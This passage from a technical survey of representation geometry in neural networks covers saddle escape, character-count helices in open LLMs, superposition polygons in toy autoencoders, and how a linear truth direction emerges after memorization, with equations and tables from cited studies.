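| Output uv | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Loss | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Curvature along u = v | −1.00 | −0.98 | −0.31 | 1.06 | 1.83 |

The loss hardly changes at first, then falls quickly. The curvature becomes positive once the output exceeds 1/3. With starting weights of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the output reaches one half at time 2.3 instead of 4.6. The output follows the equation that Saxe and colleagues derived for a single mode, with the mode's strength set to 1.

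The low rank appears when matrices replace u and v, because the strongest pattern in the data then grows fastest and a change that consists of a single pattern has rank one. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) proves for a class of deep networks that the first escape from zero has rank one when the starting weights are small enough. The result holds with certainty for networks with three layers and with a probability of at least one half for deeper ones.

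Attention multiplies more than two sets of weights, which can make the delay much longer. If the output is the product of four equal weights c, then dc/dt is about c³ near zero, and escape from a starting value c₀ takes about 1/(2c₀²) units of time. This is 50 units when c₀ is 0.1 and 5,000 when it is 0.01. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) derives the same inverse-square dependence for attention heads in a simplified model. Because each head starts from different random weights, one escapes before the others.

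With four weights, the curvature along the direction of growth is −3c² + 7c⁶. It starts close to zero, becomes negative as the weights grow, and later turns positive. This fits a temporary direction of negative curvature better than the two-weight example does, where the curvature is negative from the start.

Such predictions also work outside toy examples. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) compared predicted and observed escape times on two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. After calibration on MNIST, the predicted scaling held across datasets and starting sizes.

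In the abstract, Chaudhari reports that smaller starting weights delay the transition, but not by how much. The size of the delay would help distinguish a logarithmic dependence on the starting weights, as with two weights, from an inverse-square one. Saddle escape can explain why the curve appears suddenly after a plateau, but not why the network represents the count as a curve, since a network can also leave a saddle by learning a single direction.

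### The curve in open models

In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the curve in open models, using web documents wrapped at 150 characters. In Llama-3.1-8B, three principal components captured 97 percent of the variance among the averages for each count, and the averages formed a helix. Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B also had ordered curves. Individual autoencoder features in Llama again covered limited ranges, and one feature peaked near 62 characters.

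GPT-2-XL predicted only 19.7 percent of the line breaks, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 percent. GPT-2's curve was also less orderly, and a linear probe on it reached an R² of only 0.36, compared with 0.79 for Llama. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that training data matter more than model size, because some datasets contain more text with fixed line widths.

They also report that in the stronger models the helix makes one turn in about 155 characters, close to the wrapping width. This may partly reflect the method because, as with the years, the first two components of a smooth open curve tend to form an arch that goes most of the way around the centre, whatever range of counts one plots.

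Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a similar mechanism for other tasks in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Three attention heads track the distance to a target length, for instance when the model writes a sentence of exactly ten words. They then gave the model two random strings of equal length, followed by a third. The heads' keys encoded the length of the earlier strings on one curve, and their queries encoded the position in the current string on another. The two curves lined up where position and length matched. When they patched in the closing delimiters of shorter strings, the model typically ended the third string near the shorter length.

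The evidence is weaker for some other ordered quantities. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. They report a one-dimensional curve for how deeply brackets are nested, because one component explained over 90 percent of the variance among the averages. But in Gemma-2-2B, depths 2 to 10 had nearly identical directions and only depth 0 stood apart. One distant point and a tight cluster would also put most of the variance in one component, without any curve. For the order of magnitude of a number, they found four or five components and no clear order. Their ablations tested whether probes could still read each quantity, not whether the models' output changed.

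### Training a model towards a helix

Researchers can also use a known shape as a training target. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to make its character-count curve more like an ideal helix. They trained a low-rank adapter, a small addition to the weights, and left the original weights unchanged. The ideal position for a count of v characters was

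(cos(2πv/T), sin(2πv/T), v/T)

after rotation and scaling to fit the model's existing curve. At layer 5, the training loss measured how far the average representation of each count was from its ideal position. A second term controlled how widely individual representations scattered around their average. Nothing in the loss depended on whether the model predicted line breaks correctly.

Line breaking improved all the same. Todd and colleagues trained on widths up to 150 characters and tested on widths up to 300. They compared the result with an adapter trained in the usual way, on the line breaks themselves:

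| Model | Average error in characters | Fit to the helix (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.5 | 0.69 |
| Trained on line breaks | 4.6 | 0.73 |
| Trained towards the helix | 7.3 | 0.93 |

The two adapters differed by only about 0.4 characters when the model had seen five or more earlier lines as examples, and by more when it had seen one to three.

A cleaner helix can't be the whole explanation, because the adapter trained on line breaks made fewer errors with a much poorer fit. In a patching experiment, Todd and colleagues copied just the three helix coordinates from either fine-tuned model into the original, and the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. The original model does rely on this part of the representation, since removing the curve's three main components sharply increased errors, but sharpening it alone barely helps. The helix target also supplies the exact character count of every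 training token, which the adapter may use to improve representations outside the three coordinates.

The same pattern appeared in questions such as "Which month is four months after June?" Todd and colleagues trained an adapter towards ideal circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, which raised accuracy from 36.3 to 73.3 percent. Ordinary training on the answers reached 71.9 percent. Copying the sharpened circles into the original model gave only 37.3 percent, but copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the improvement.

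## Feature directions that settle into polygons in a toy model

Months and character counts have an order that a curve can reflect. Features with no order can also form a regular shape if a network has too few dimensions to keep their directions at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* with a small autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then rebuild it. The inputs already consist of separate features, so any shape must come from how the network arranges the feature directions.

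Sparsity here means that each input has only a few active features. The compressed representation of an input is therefore a sum of a few feature directions, which amounts to dictionary sparsity with a dictionary known in advance.

### More features than dimensions

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network computes

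h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where h has only m entries, fewer than n. Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. The same weights compress the input and rebuild it, b adds an adjustable bias to each output, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimizes the average of

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. In the examples below, all features are equally important.

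If only feature i is active, with a value of 1, the output for feature j before ReLU is Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ. Any overlap between the two directions therefore disturbs that output, which researchers call interference. Without ReLU, the best the network can do is keep the m strongest principal components. With ReLU, negative interference is harmless when only one feature is active.

A network with one dimension for two features could store the first feature and ignore the second, or give them opposite directions, W = (1, −1). With opposite directions and no bias, the input (0.8, 0) gives h = 0.8 and the output (0.8, 0), which is exact because ReLU removes the −0.8. The input (0.8, 0.6) gives h = 0.2 and the output (0.2, 0), which is badly wrong.

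Both features are active in a fraction p² of inputs, where p = 1 − S, and the average loss with opposite directions is p²/3. If the network ignores the second feature and outputs its average, the loss is p/3 − p²/4, so opposite directions are better when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.003 with opposite directions and 0.031 when the second feature is ignored. Elhage and colleagues found this kind of abrupt switch in both their calculations and trained networks.

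### The pentagon

With five sparse features and two dimensions, the best arrangement is a regular pentagon. Five of the ten pairs of features are neighbours, 72 degrees apart, and the other five pairs are 144 degrees apart. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, calculated the best length and bias for inputs with exactly one active feature. The length is 1.17 and the bias is −0.28. When feature 1 has a value of 1 and the others are zero, the outputs are:

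| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with feature 1 (length 1) | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Output with length 1 and no bias | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Output with the best length and bias | 1.09 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |

The negative bias reduces the interference between neighbours, and the extra length makes up for most of what the bias subtracts from the active feature's output. If feature 1 has a value of 0.5, its output is 0.40 and all the others are zero. But if its value is below about 0.21, its own output is zero too.

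A square made of two opposite pairs would rebuild four features exactly but lose the fifth. Chen and colleagues' formula gives the square a loss of at least 0.057, compared with 0.016 for the pentagon. According to *Toy Models of Superposition*, the best arrangement switches from the pentagon to the square when one feature becomes about 2.5 times rarer than the others. Training rarely moves a network from one of these shapes to the other, so Elhage and colleagues trained each network several times and kept the version with the lowest loss.

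The pentagon also depends on whether the loss counts errors on inactive features. *Alternative Models of Superposition*, an exploratory post based on about 30 hours of work, describes a loss that counts only errors on active features. Interference with inactive features then adds nothing to the loss, and dozens of features fit into two dimensions.

### Shares of a dimension

In larger networks, we can't see the shapes directly. Elhage and colleagues instead measured what share of a dimension each feature receives:

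Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features j, including i. For a pentagon of unit vectors, the share is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 2/5. It is 1/2 for an opposite pair, 2/3 for a triangle and 3/4 for a tetrahedron.

In networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at these fractions. The features had split into small groups at right angles to each other, so each feature interfered only with others in its group. A network with many dimensions can therefore contain many small polygons and pairs instead of one large shape.

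### Jumps and stages during training

The shares also change in jumps during training. Elhage and colleagues followed one network in which all the features ended up in opposite pairs. Some features jumped from one share to another or swapped places, and the loss dropped suddenly each time. They suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger networks consist of many small jumps like these, but they did not test this.

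Another network stored six features in three dimensions. The features came in two sets of three, and all the features in a set became active together. Training passed through distinct stages, each matching a geometric change and a section of the loss curve. The network first learned the linear solution that PCA would give, then moved to a better nonlinear one. Its feature directions ended up forming an octahedron, with each feature opposite one from the other set. Other runs took different routes after the early stages, and some went directly to a different shape, an antiprism.

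The theory of Saxe and colleagues may explain why the linear solution comes first. In this data, two patterns measure the overall activity of each set, and the rest distinguish the features within a set. If each set is active in 10 percent of inputs, the first two patterns have about nine times the variance of the others, so a linear network would learn them much earlier. The features of a set would at first share a direction and separate later. The network's representation therefore starts out lower-dimensional than it ends up, even though the data consist of separate features. This partly resembles the account in which a low-dimensional shape comes first, but the early stage is a coarse grouping rather than a smooth curve.

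### Polygons as critical points

Chen and colleagues explained the plateaus between jumps for networks with two hidden dimensions. They proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the loss has no slope. Training slows down near such points, as it does near the saddle in the line-breaking transformer. If a polygon has fewer corners than there are features, the network leaves some features out.

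Each polygon also has variants. The network may always output a missing feature's average value instead of zero, which lowers the loss slightly. In a square, a large negative bias can switch off the output for one or more corners.

For six features, training moved from squares with corners switched off towards more complete ones. The longest sequence that Chen and colleagues report continued to the pentagon. Their formula gives the losses for the two squares below, in which some missing features have their average as output:

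| Arrangement | Features stored | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Square with one corner switched off | 3 | 0.153 |
| Square | 4 | 0.104 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 0.069 |
| Pentagon, with the average as output for the sixth feature | 5 | 0.062 |
| Hexagon (not reached from the pentagon) | 6 | 0.048 |

The starting weights made this order more likely. In one set of experiments, Chen and colleagues started training close to a square so that it would pass through high-loss arrangements. In the other, they started 400 runs from weights drawn at random from those that were plausible given only 100 examples. Neither set of experiments shows how often a network with ordinary random starting weights would follow the whole sequence.

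The missing hexagon is informative because it has the lowest loss in the table. Chen and colleagues compared training with Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights after seeing N examples. Roughly speaking, it favours the arrangement with the smallest value of

N × loss + λ log N

where λ measures complexity. For these polygons, λ is half the number of independent directions in which a small change to the weights alters the loss. It is 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon, because the hexagon has to fix two more weights and one more bias. With few examples, the simpler pentagon wins, while with many examples the lower loss matters more. The theory predicted a switch at about 600 examples, and random sampling of the weights showed one between 600 and 700.

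In ordinary training on 1,000 examples, Chen and colleagues never saw a network move from the pentagon to the hexagon, although Bayesian learning favours the hexagon with that many examples. They suggest that the move may be possible but very unlikely at any single step. The polygon a network ends up with may therefore depend on the course of its training as well as on which arrangement has the lowest loss.

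Discrete stages may also be less visible in networks that store many features. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) studies a toy network that learns to imitate another, and reports that it learned features one after another when it had no superposition. When superposition mixed the features together, training instead followed a single power law with an exponent of about 1, regardless of the data.

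### Polygons made of training examples

Elhage and colleagues trained their autoencoder on an unlimited supply of new inputs, so it could not memorize them. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of autoencoder on a fixed set of inputs. Each input had 10,000 features, about ten of them active, and the autoencoder had to compress it into two dimensions. They scaled all inputs to the same length.

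With few training examples, the feature directions were scattered irregularly, but the hidden vectors of the T examples formed a regular polygon with T corners. With 5,000 or more examples, five of the 10,000 features formed a pentagon and the network barely represented the rest. Between these extremes, neither the examples nor the features formed a clean shape, and the loss on new inputs rose and then fell as the number of examples increased.

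Examples can form much larger polygons than features because they always appear at full strength and two random examples share an active feature only about 1 percent of the time. If 20 examples each act like a single feature with a value of 1, neighbours in a 20-sided polygon are 18 degrees apart, which gives their unit vectors a dot product of 0.95. A squared length of 20.4 and a bias of −19.4 would still give an output of 1 for the right example and 0 for its neighbours. An ordinary feature at half strength would reach only 10.2 before the bias, so its output would be 0.

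Henighan and colleagues observed the change from memorized examples to features by training separate networks on datasets of different sizes and comparing them after 50,000 updates. Their main results therefore do not show a single network first arranging its examples in a polygon and later replacing them with features. The modulo-113 network did go from memorization to a general solution during one run, but this does not imply that the toy network would do the same.

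Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, replicated the three regimes in comments published with the paper, although in his networks the features took over only at 20,000 examples. He found that, at least in two dimensions, features appear once each has occurred about ten times in the training set, which takes about 10,000 examples when features are active 0.1 percent of the time. The strength of weight decay did not affect this threshold. Varma and colleagues similarly predicted that weight decay does not change the critical dataset size for grokking. Jermyn also showed that a network can store examples and features together. When one example occurred five times among 30,000, the network stored it alongside four ordinary features, in place of a fifth.

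### Circles from correlated features

The features in the pentagon are independent of each other. Words in real text are not, and Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found that correlations can turn interference into an advantage. They first trained autoencoders on 12 artificial features arranged in a cycle, in which neighbours tended to be active together. The result depended on the number of hidden dimensions:

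- With fewer than six dimensions, the feature directions followed the circular pattern in the data.
- With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs.
- With 12, every feature had its own direction at right angles to the others, and the circle disappeared.

A circle can work without ReLU. If 12 features always rise and fall together in a single wave around the cycle, a network with two dimensions can rebuild every feature exactly, with the bias supplying a constant. Each feature's direction has a squared length of 1/6, so the feature contributes one sixth of its own output and the other features contribute the rest. The squared weights add up to 2, compared with 12 for 12 separate directions of length 1. Weight decay and a shortage of dimensions therefore both favour the circle.

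Prieto and colleagues then used Wikipedia text with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Each input recorded which words occurred in a passage, but not their order or number. In an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, for the same reason that co-occurrence counts produce one in word embeddings. "December" also helped reconstruct "Christmas". When all the months were present, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancelled out. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, so recovering them did not require ReLU to remove interference.

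For other words, the network used both mechanisms. It reconstructed "Beatles" poorly when that was the only input word, but context improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of passages containing the word. In passages about similar subjects that did not mention the band, ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false signal.

Elhage and colleagues found that correlated features tend to lie at right angles when there is enough room, so their result only seems to contradict this one. With less room, the features lay side by side, and with still less they merged into their principal component. Prieto and colleagues likewise found separate directions when dimensions were plentiful and a low-dimensional pattern when they were scarce. Their sequence from circle to pairs to separate directions comes from comparing finished networks of different sizes, so it does not show the order of events during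 training.

A circle in a trained network can come from features that share space because they occur together, or from coordinates that the network computes with. In modular addition, the training data need not contain pairs of numbers that occur together more often than others. Prieto and colleagues attribute the circles in this task to the cosines and sines that the network computes with, and their ablation results are consistent with those of Nanda and colleagues. Similarly, a network that learned which of two US cities lies further north or west arranged the cities like a map, although the data contained no correlations between cities.

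### What given features leave open

The toy model is useful for testing methods that decompose networks because its true features are known, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses it this way. But the toy model cannot show how a network discovers features, because the autoencoder receives each feature as a separate number and only has to reproduce it. A language model receives tokens and has to compute features from them, such as whether a passage is about winter or how full a line of text is.

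For the same reason, we cannot learn from the toy model whether a language model first forms separate directions and then joins them into a shape. An experimenter could supply an angle, such as the time of year, as 12 separate months or as a cosine and a sine, and this choice would determine what counts as a feature before training began. Elhage and colleagues think there is a good chance that the neat polygons are at least partly specific to their model. In a real network, features differ in frequency and importance and occur together in complicated ways, so even if superposition is common, its geometry may be much less regular.

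## A direction for truth that appears after memorization

A language model has to compute from its input whether a statement is true. In many language models, a linear probe can separate the representations of true statements, such as "2 + 2 = 4", from those of false ones, such as "The capital of France is Rome". In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers that develop a direction separating the two, and worked out how it arises. In their work, "true" means only that a subject has the attribute that usually accompanies it in the training data.

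The relevant kind of sparsity is dictionary sparsity, because a single direction is enough to describe the property.

### Why truth helps to predict the next token

Each training sequence consists of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes in a sequence are correct. Otherwise both are random, as in "France Rome Japan Oslo". Style does not distinguish the two kinds of sequence.

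In the main experiment, ρ was 0.99 and there were 512 subjects and 512 attributes. If a network has memorized all the facts but ignores whether the first statement is true, its best prediction for the last token gives about 99 percent to the correct attribute and spreads the remaining 1 percent over all 512. Its loss on a random sequence is then usually ln(512/0.01), or 10.8. A network that used the first statement to detect a random sequence could give every attribute the same probability, for a loss of ln 512, or 6.2. The loss falls by 4.6 on the 1 percent of sequences that are random and by 0.01 on each of the others, so the average loss falls by about 0.056.

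When there are many attributes, the saving is −ρ ln ρ − (1−ρ) ln(1−ρ). It is largest at ρ = 0.5, where it reaches 0.69.

To check whether real text has a similar pattern, Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. In such labelling schemes, "false" normally means that the article presents the event as not having happened. About 2.1 percent of the events were labelled certainly false, and two events from the same article both had that label about twice as often as chance would predict. This suggests that denials cluster, but it is little evidence about false claims.

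### A long gap between the two phases

The main network had one attention layer followed by normalization, and no MLP. Ravfogel and colleagues trained it on batches of 128 sequences and regularly fitted linear probes to its hidden representations, using equal numbers of true and false sequences.

Within 1,000 batches, the network predicted the correct attribute on over 99 percent of the true sequences. It was equally, but wrongly, confident on the false ones. Probes could not yet separate true sequences from false ones. After around 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences, a linear separation emerged abruptly at the second subject, the position from which the network predicts the last attribute. At about the same time, the network began assigning less probability to the memorized attribute after a false statement.

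The network can't have learned the false statements one by one. With ρ = 0.99, a million sequences contain about 10,000 random ones, and so about 20,000 false pairs. There are 512 × 511 = 261,632 possible false pairs, so most of those in the probes' test data had probably not appeared in training.

### How normalization separates true from false

Normalization divides a vector by its length, up to a constant factor, so all vectors come out equally long. To see why this matters, Ravfogel and colleagues analysed a simpler network whose embeddings are fixed and at right angles to each other. Its attention takes a plain average over the tokens so far, after multiplying each by a matrix W. Training changes only W, which comes to act roughly as follows:

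W e(x) = −α e(x) + β u(g(x))

W e(y) = α e(g⁻¹(y)) − β u(y)

Here e(x) and e(y) are the embeddings of a subject x and an attribute y, g(x) is the correct attribute for x, and g⁻¹(y) is the subject that y belongs to. The vector u(y) is the direction that raises the logit of y. "France" thus contributes "Paris minus France", and "Paris" contributes "France minus Paris". These contributions cancel in the true statement "France Paris". In the false statement "France Rome", the contributions add up to "Paris minus France plus Italy minus Rome", which makes the vector longer.

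A linear probe cannot use this difference in length directly. For example, the statements "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" are true, while "France Rome" and "Italy Paris" are false. Each token makes the same contribution to a statement's vector whatever it is paired with, so the two true vectors have the same sum as the two false ones. If a probe scored both true statements above a threshold, it would have to score at least one false statement above it too.

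Two dimensions are enough to show how normalization removes this obstacle. Each vector also contains a component that marks the token's position in the sequence and is the same for every statement. Let this be the horizontal coordinate, with a value of 1, and let the vertical coordinate hold the remainder. The two false statements have exactly opposite remainders, so we can place them at 2 and −2:

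| Statement | Before normalization | Length | After normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| France Paris | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Italy Rome | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| France Rome | (1, 2) | 2.24 | (0.45, 0.89) |
| Italy Paris | (1, −2) | 2.24 | (0.45, −0.89) |

Before normalization, the true statements lie midway between the false ones, so no straight line separates the two groups. After normalization, a vertical line at 0.7 separates them. Normalization fixes the total length, so the remainder leaves less of it for the horizontal coordinate.

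The same happens in the simplified network with many facts. At the first attribute, the squared length is 2 for a true statement and 2 + (α² + β²)/2 for a false one, provided the other position terms cancel. After normalization, the position coordinate is 1 divided by the length, so it is larger for every true statement than for any false one. (The paper's proof omits a factor of ½ from the attention average, which changes the size of the gap but not the conclusion.)

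This mechanism also improves the next prediction. When the network reaches "Japan", its vector contains a component for "Tokyo". The vector is shorter after a true first statement, so normalization leaves this component larger and the network predicts "Tokyo" more confidently. After the false statement "France Rome", the vector also contains a component for "Paris", and in the simplified network "Paris" and "Tokyo" get equal logits.

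The fully trained network learned a related solution. Along the first principal component, its embeddings of a subject and the correct attribute were roughly opposite, so they nearly cancelled when attention averaged them. Probes performed at chance before normalization but succeeded after it. Four of five three-layer networks instead detected the mismatch at the first attribute and copied the result to the second subject in the next layer.

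### What delays the direction

In the simplified network, the part of W that maps subjects to their attributes formed first, then the subtractions, and finally the part that maps attributes back to subjects. The subtractions arise because normalization fixes the output's length, so the network can increase the share of "Paris" only by reducing the share of something else, such as "France".

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that three large gradient steps are enough to produce this structure, two to improve how the network predicts the first attribute and one to improve how it predicts the second. Because the proof fixes which prediction each step improves, it does not explain why the trained network needed thousands of additional batches.

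A higher share of true sequences (ρ) delayed the direction, though it still emerged at ρ = 0.999. At that value, recognizing false sequences lowers the loss by only 0.008 on average, a seventh of the reduction at 0.99. The training pressure to recognize them is therefore much weaker, which may explain the delay. Ravfogel and colleagues leave a theory of the exact timing to later work.

When the training data contained only true sequences, the fully trained network never developed the direction, but the simplified network did, even though the direction gave it no benefit. Attention probably explains the difference. When Ravfogel and colleagues analysed trainable attention, they found that training on true sequences shifts it to the current subject. The network then no longer uses the earlier statement, so it has nothing to compare.

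### Facts that remain in memory

As in grokking, a general structure appears long after memorization. In the modulo-113 network, though, the circles and the memorized answers were two ways to solve the same problem, and weight decay removed the memorized answers during cleanup. The transformer has no general solution that could replace its memorized facts, because no rule can derive Paris from France.

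The paper does not make the comparison with grokking, but its analysis supports the view that the direction is built on the memorized facts. The mapping from "France" to "Paris" remains in the final W, and without it "Paris" would have nothing to cancel. Training also strengthens this mapping in the three-step proof. The network assigns less probability to the memorized attribute after a false statement, but it still predicts the attribute after a true one, so the drop reflects lower confidence in the false context.

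The delay probably also has a different cause than in grokking. Weight decay drives much of the later change in grokking, but here it was only 0.00001, and the training loss could still fall by 0.056 after memorization. The delay therefore looks more like a plateau before an ordinary improvement, as in the transformer that learned to break lines, than a slow replacement of one solution by another.

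### Truth in natural language and pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the experiment with short English statements from CounterFact, a collection of facts about relations such as where people were born or which languages they speak. They trained small transformers, now with MLPs, on one relation at a time and again paired true statements with true ones and false with false. In every run, memorization came before the linear separation. In a one-layer network, the probe's accuracy rose early, dipped and rose again, so the separation does not always appear in a single step.

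Llama-3-8B, a fully pretrained model, showed some of the expected behaviour. The probability it gave to the correct ending of a statement was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the average true and average false representations at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct answer, even after false context. This suggests that the direction affects what the model predicts. The results don't show that the model acquired the direction because false statements cluster in its training text, since language models also imitate other patterns in their prompts.

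Training seems to be necessary. *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, a 2025 paper, trained four kinds of probes on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. With the pretrained weights, all four scored 1.0.

For the order of events, Ravfogel and colleagues turned to the checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. They gave the model statements after context that was either entirely true or entirely false and recorded how often it completed the statement correctly. They also measured how well a probe could identify the kind of context, and how much more uncertain the model was after false context:

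| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUC | Extra uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see signs of the two phases in these figures, but the signs are weak. The probe improved while the model was still memorizing, without a long delay or a sudden jump. They suggest this is because the model keeps encountering new facts. The small differences in AUC are also unreliable, because the untrained model should score close to 0.5 but scored 0.38.

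In Pythia, the separation builds up gradually over many layers, and they found no evidence that normalization produces it. The small transformers therefore show one way a truth direction can form, but pretrained models may well form one differently.

A model's use of truth may also be less steady than these averages suggest. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave checkpoints of the OLMo3 models labelled examples of obviously true and false claims, then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. From checkpoint to checkpoint, the models switched back and forth between judging by what is true and by what sounds true. Because the test looked only at the models' answers, it can't show whether the truth direction itself appeared and disappeared or whether the models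 used it only at some checkpoints.

### When one direction serves several contexts

A probe that separates true from false birthplaces might fail on languages if each relation had its own truth direction. Ravfogel and colleagues left generalization between relations to later work. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) study the general form of this problem, using shape and colour instead of truth. They subtract the representation of a red circle from that of a red square, and do the same for the blue shapes. Their measure of abstraction is the cosine of the angle between the two resulting vectors. A cosine of 1 means that the same direction represents shape in both colours.

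They solved for its path through training in a linear network with two layers and squared-error loss, under two main assumptions. The output weights are always the best ones for the current representation, as if they learned much faster than the other weights. The inputs, targets and starting representation also have a symmetry that splits them into independent patterns. One pattern represents shape regardless of colour, and another, the interaction, represents the part of the shape difference that reverses when the colour changes. If their strengths in the representation are S and I, the abstraction is

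(S − I)/(S + I)

As in the linear networks of Saxe and colleagues, each pattern grows separately. Its strength λ follows

dλ/dt = 2γab·λ/(1 + γλ)²

where a and b are the pattern's strengths in the inputs and targets, and γ is the inverse of the penalty on large output weights. Growth is exponential at first, at a rate proportional to ab, and slows once λ is large. The strengths then grow with the square root of time, so the final ratio of I to S is the square root of the ratio of their values of ab.

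Suppose this last ratio is 0.04. The final abstraction is then (1 − 0.2)/(1 + 0.2) = 0.67. With both strengths starting at 0.001, γ = 1 and time in units that make 2ab equal to 1 for shape, solving the equation gives:

| Time | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstraction | 0 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.997 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The shape direction becomes almost identical for both colours early in training and stays that way for a long time, then diverges between them as the network learns the interaction. Yang and colleagues prove that smaller starting weights bring peak abstraction closer to 1, and that the time spent near the peak grows with the logarithm of the inverse of the weights' size. In this example, starting strengths a thousand times smaller would delay the decline by about 170 time units. Training may therefore end while the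 direction still looks permanent. If either the inputs or the targets contain no interaction, the final abstraction is 1 and no decline follows.

The theory's main predictions held in small convolutional networks trained on images of red and blue cubes and spheres. Their highest abstraction was lower when the starting weights were larger, and their final abstraction increased with network depth. These are the only networks with real inputs on which the paper tests the theory's predictions about training, and the images were computer-generated.

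Yang and colleagues' tests on large models concern a different result, their proof that in very wide networks two common types of activation function can only preserve or weaken abstraction. In Gemma 4 E2B, they studied 18 pairs of languages, each with 80 word pairs such as "water" and "agua". Removing the nonlinearity from the last MLP block raised the average cosine between translation directions from 0.21 to 0.24, and probe accuracy on new words from 94.4 to 95.3 percent. A probe can therefore be 94 percent accurate even when the directions for individual word pairs are far from parallel, as they were in the original model.

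The linear theory cannot explain where the truth direction in Ravfogel and colleagues' network comes from. With the subjects France and Italy and the attributes Paris and Rome, truth depends only on whether subject and attribute match. The sum of the two embeddings does not contain this pure interaction, so its a is zero and, under the linear theory, the truth direction would never grow. The network needs normalization to create that direction. The theory may still describe what happens next, when later layers receive a truth signal that differs somewhat between topics.

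### A single direction without an earlier curve

The network memorized the facts first, and the truth direction came from comparing them. This only partly fits the account that starts with separate pieces, because the facts stayed separate. In the simplified network, the embeddings were fixed at right angles, so this separateness was also built in. The direction did not come from a smooth shape that later became sparse, and truth has only two values here, so there is no order for a curve to reflect.

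Even so, the truth direction had a precursor with many dimensions. Before normalization, the false statements are spread around the true ones in as many directions as there are kinds of mismatch. Normalization turns their distance from the centre into location along one line. In the simplified network, this line is the position component, which every vector contained from the start. Training therefore made the vectors vary with truth along an existing direction rather than adding a new one.

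The same change would look different in a dictionary of the network's original directions. Just before normalization at the first attribute, representing a true statement takes two of these directions, one for the attribute and one for the position, while representing a false statement takes six. A sparse autoencoder trained at that point might therefore find features for individual subjects and attributes but none for truth, even though a linear probe finds a truth direction immediately after normalization.

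## Dimensionality and sparse features across the checkpoints of open language models

Researchers need checkpoints from the whole training run to follow a representation as a language model learns, and few developers release them. Pythia, from EleutherAI, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, are two model families that come with many checkpoints. Each Pythia model trained for 143,000 steps of about 2 million tokens.

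Some researchers measure how many dimensions the representations in these checkpoints take up as a whole, while others break the representations down into sparse features and follow each feature from one checkpoint to the next. Sparsity here means dictionary sparsity unless otherwise stated.

### Effective rank and spectral decay

Let pᵢ be the share of the representations' variance that lies along their i-th principal component. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, condensed all the shares into an effective rank, known as RankMe:

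RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

RankMe is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction and k if k directions share it equally. A plain ring of months has a RankMe of 2 because its cosine and sine coordinates vary equally.

Li and colleagues also measured how quickly the variances fall off from the strongest direction to the weakest. They fitted a power law in which the i-th variance is proportional to i^(−α), so a larger α means a steeper drop. With only four directions, the two measures compare as follows:

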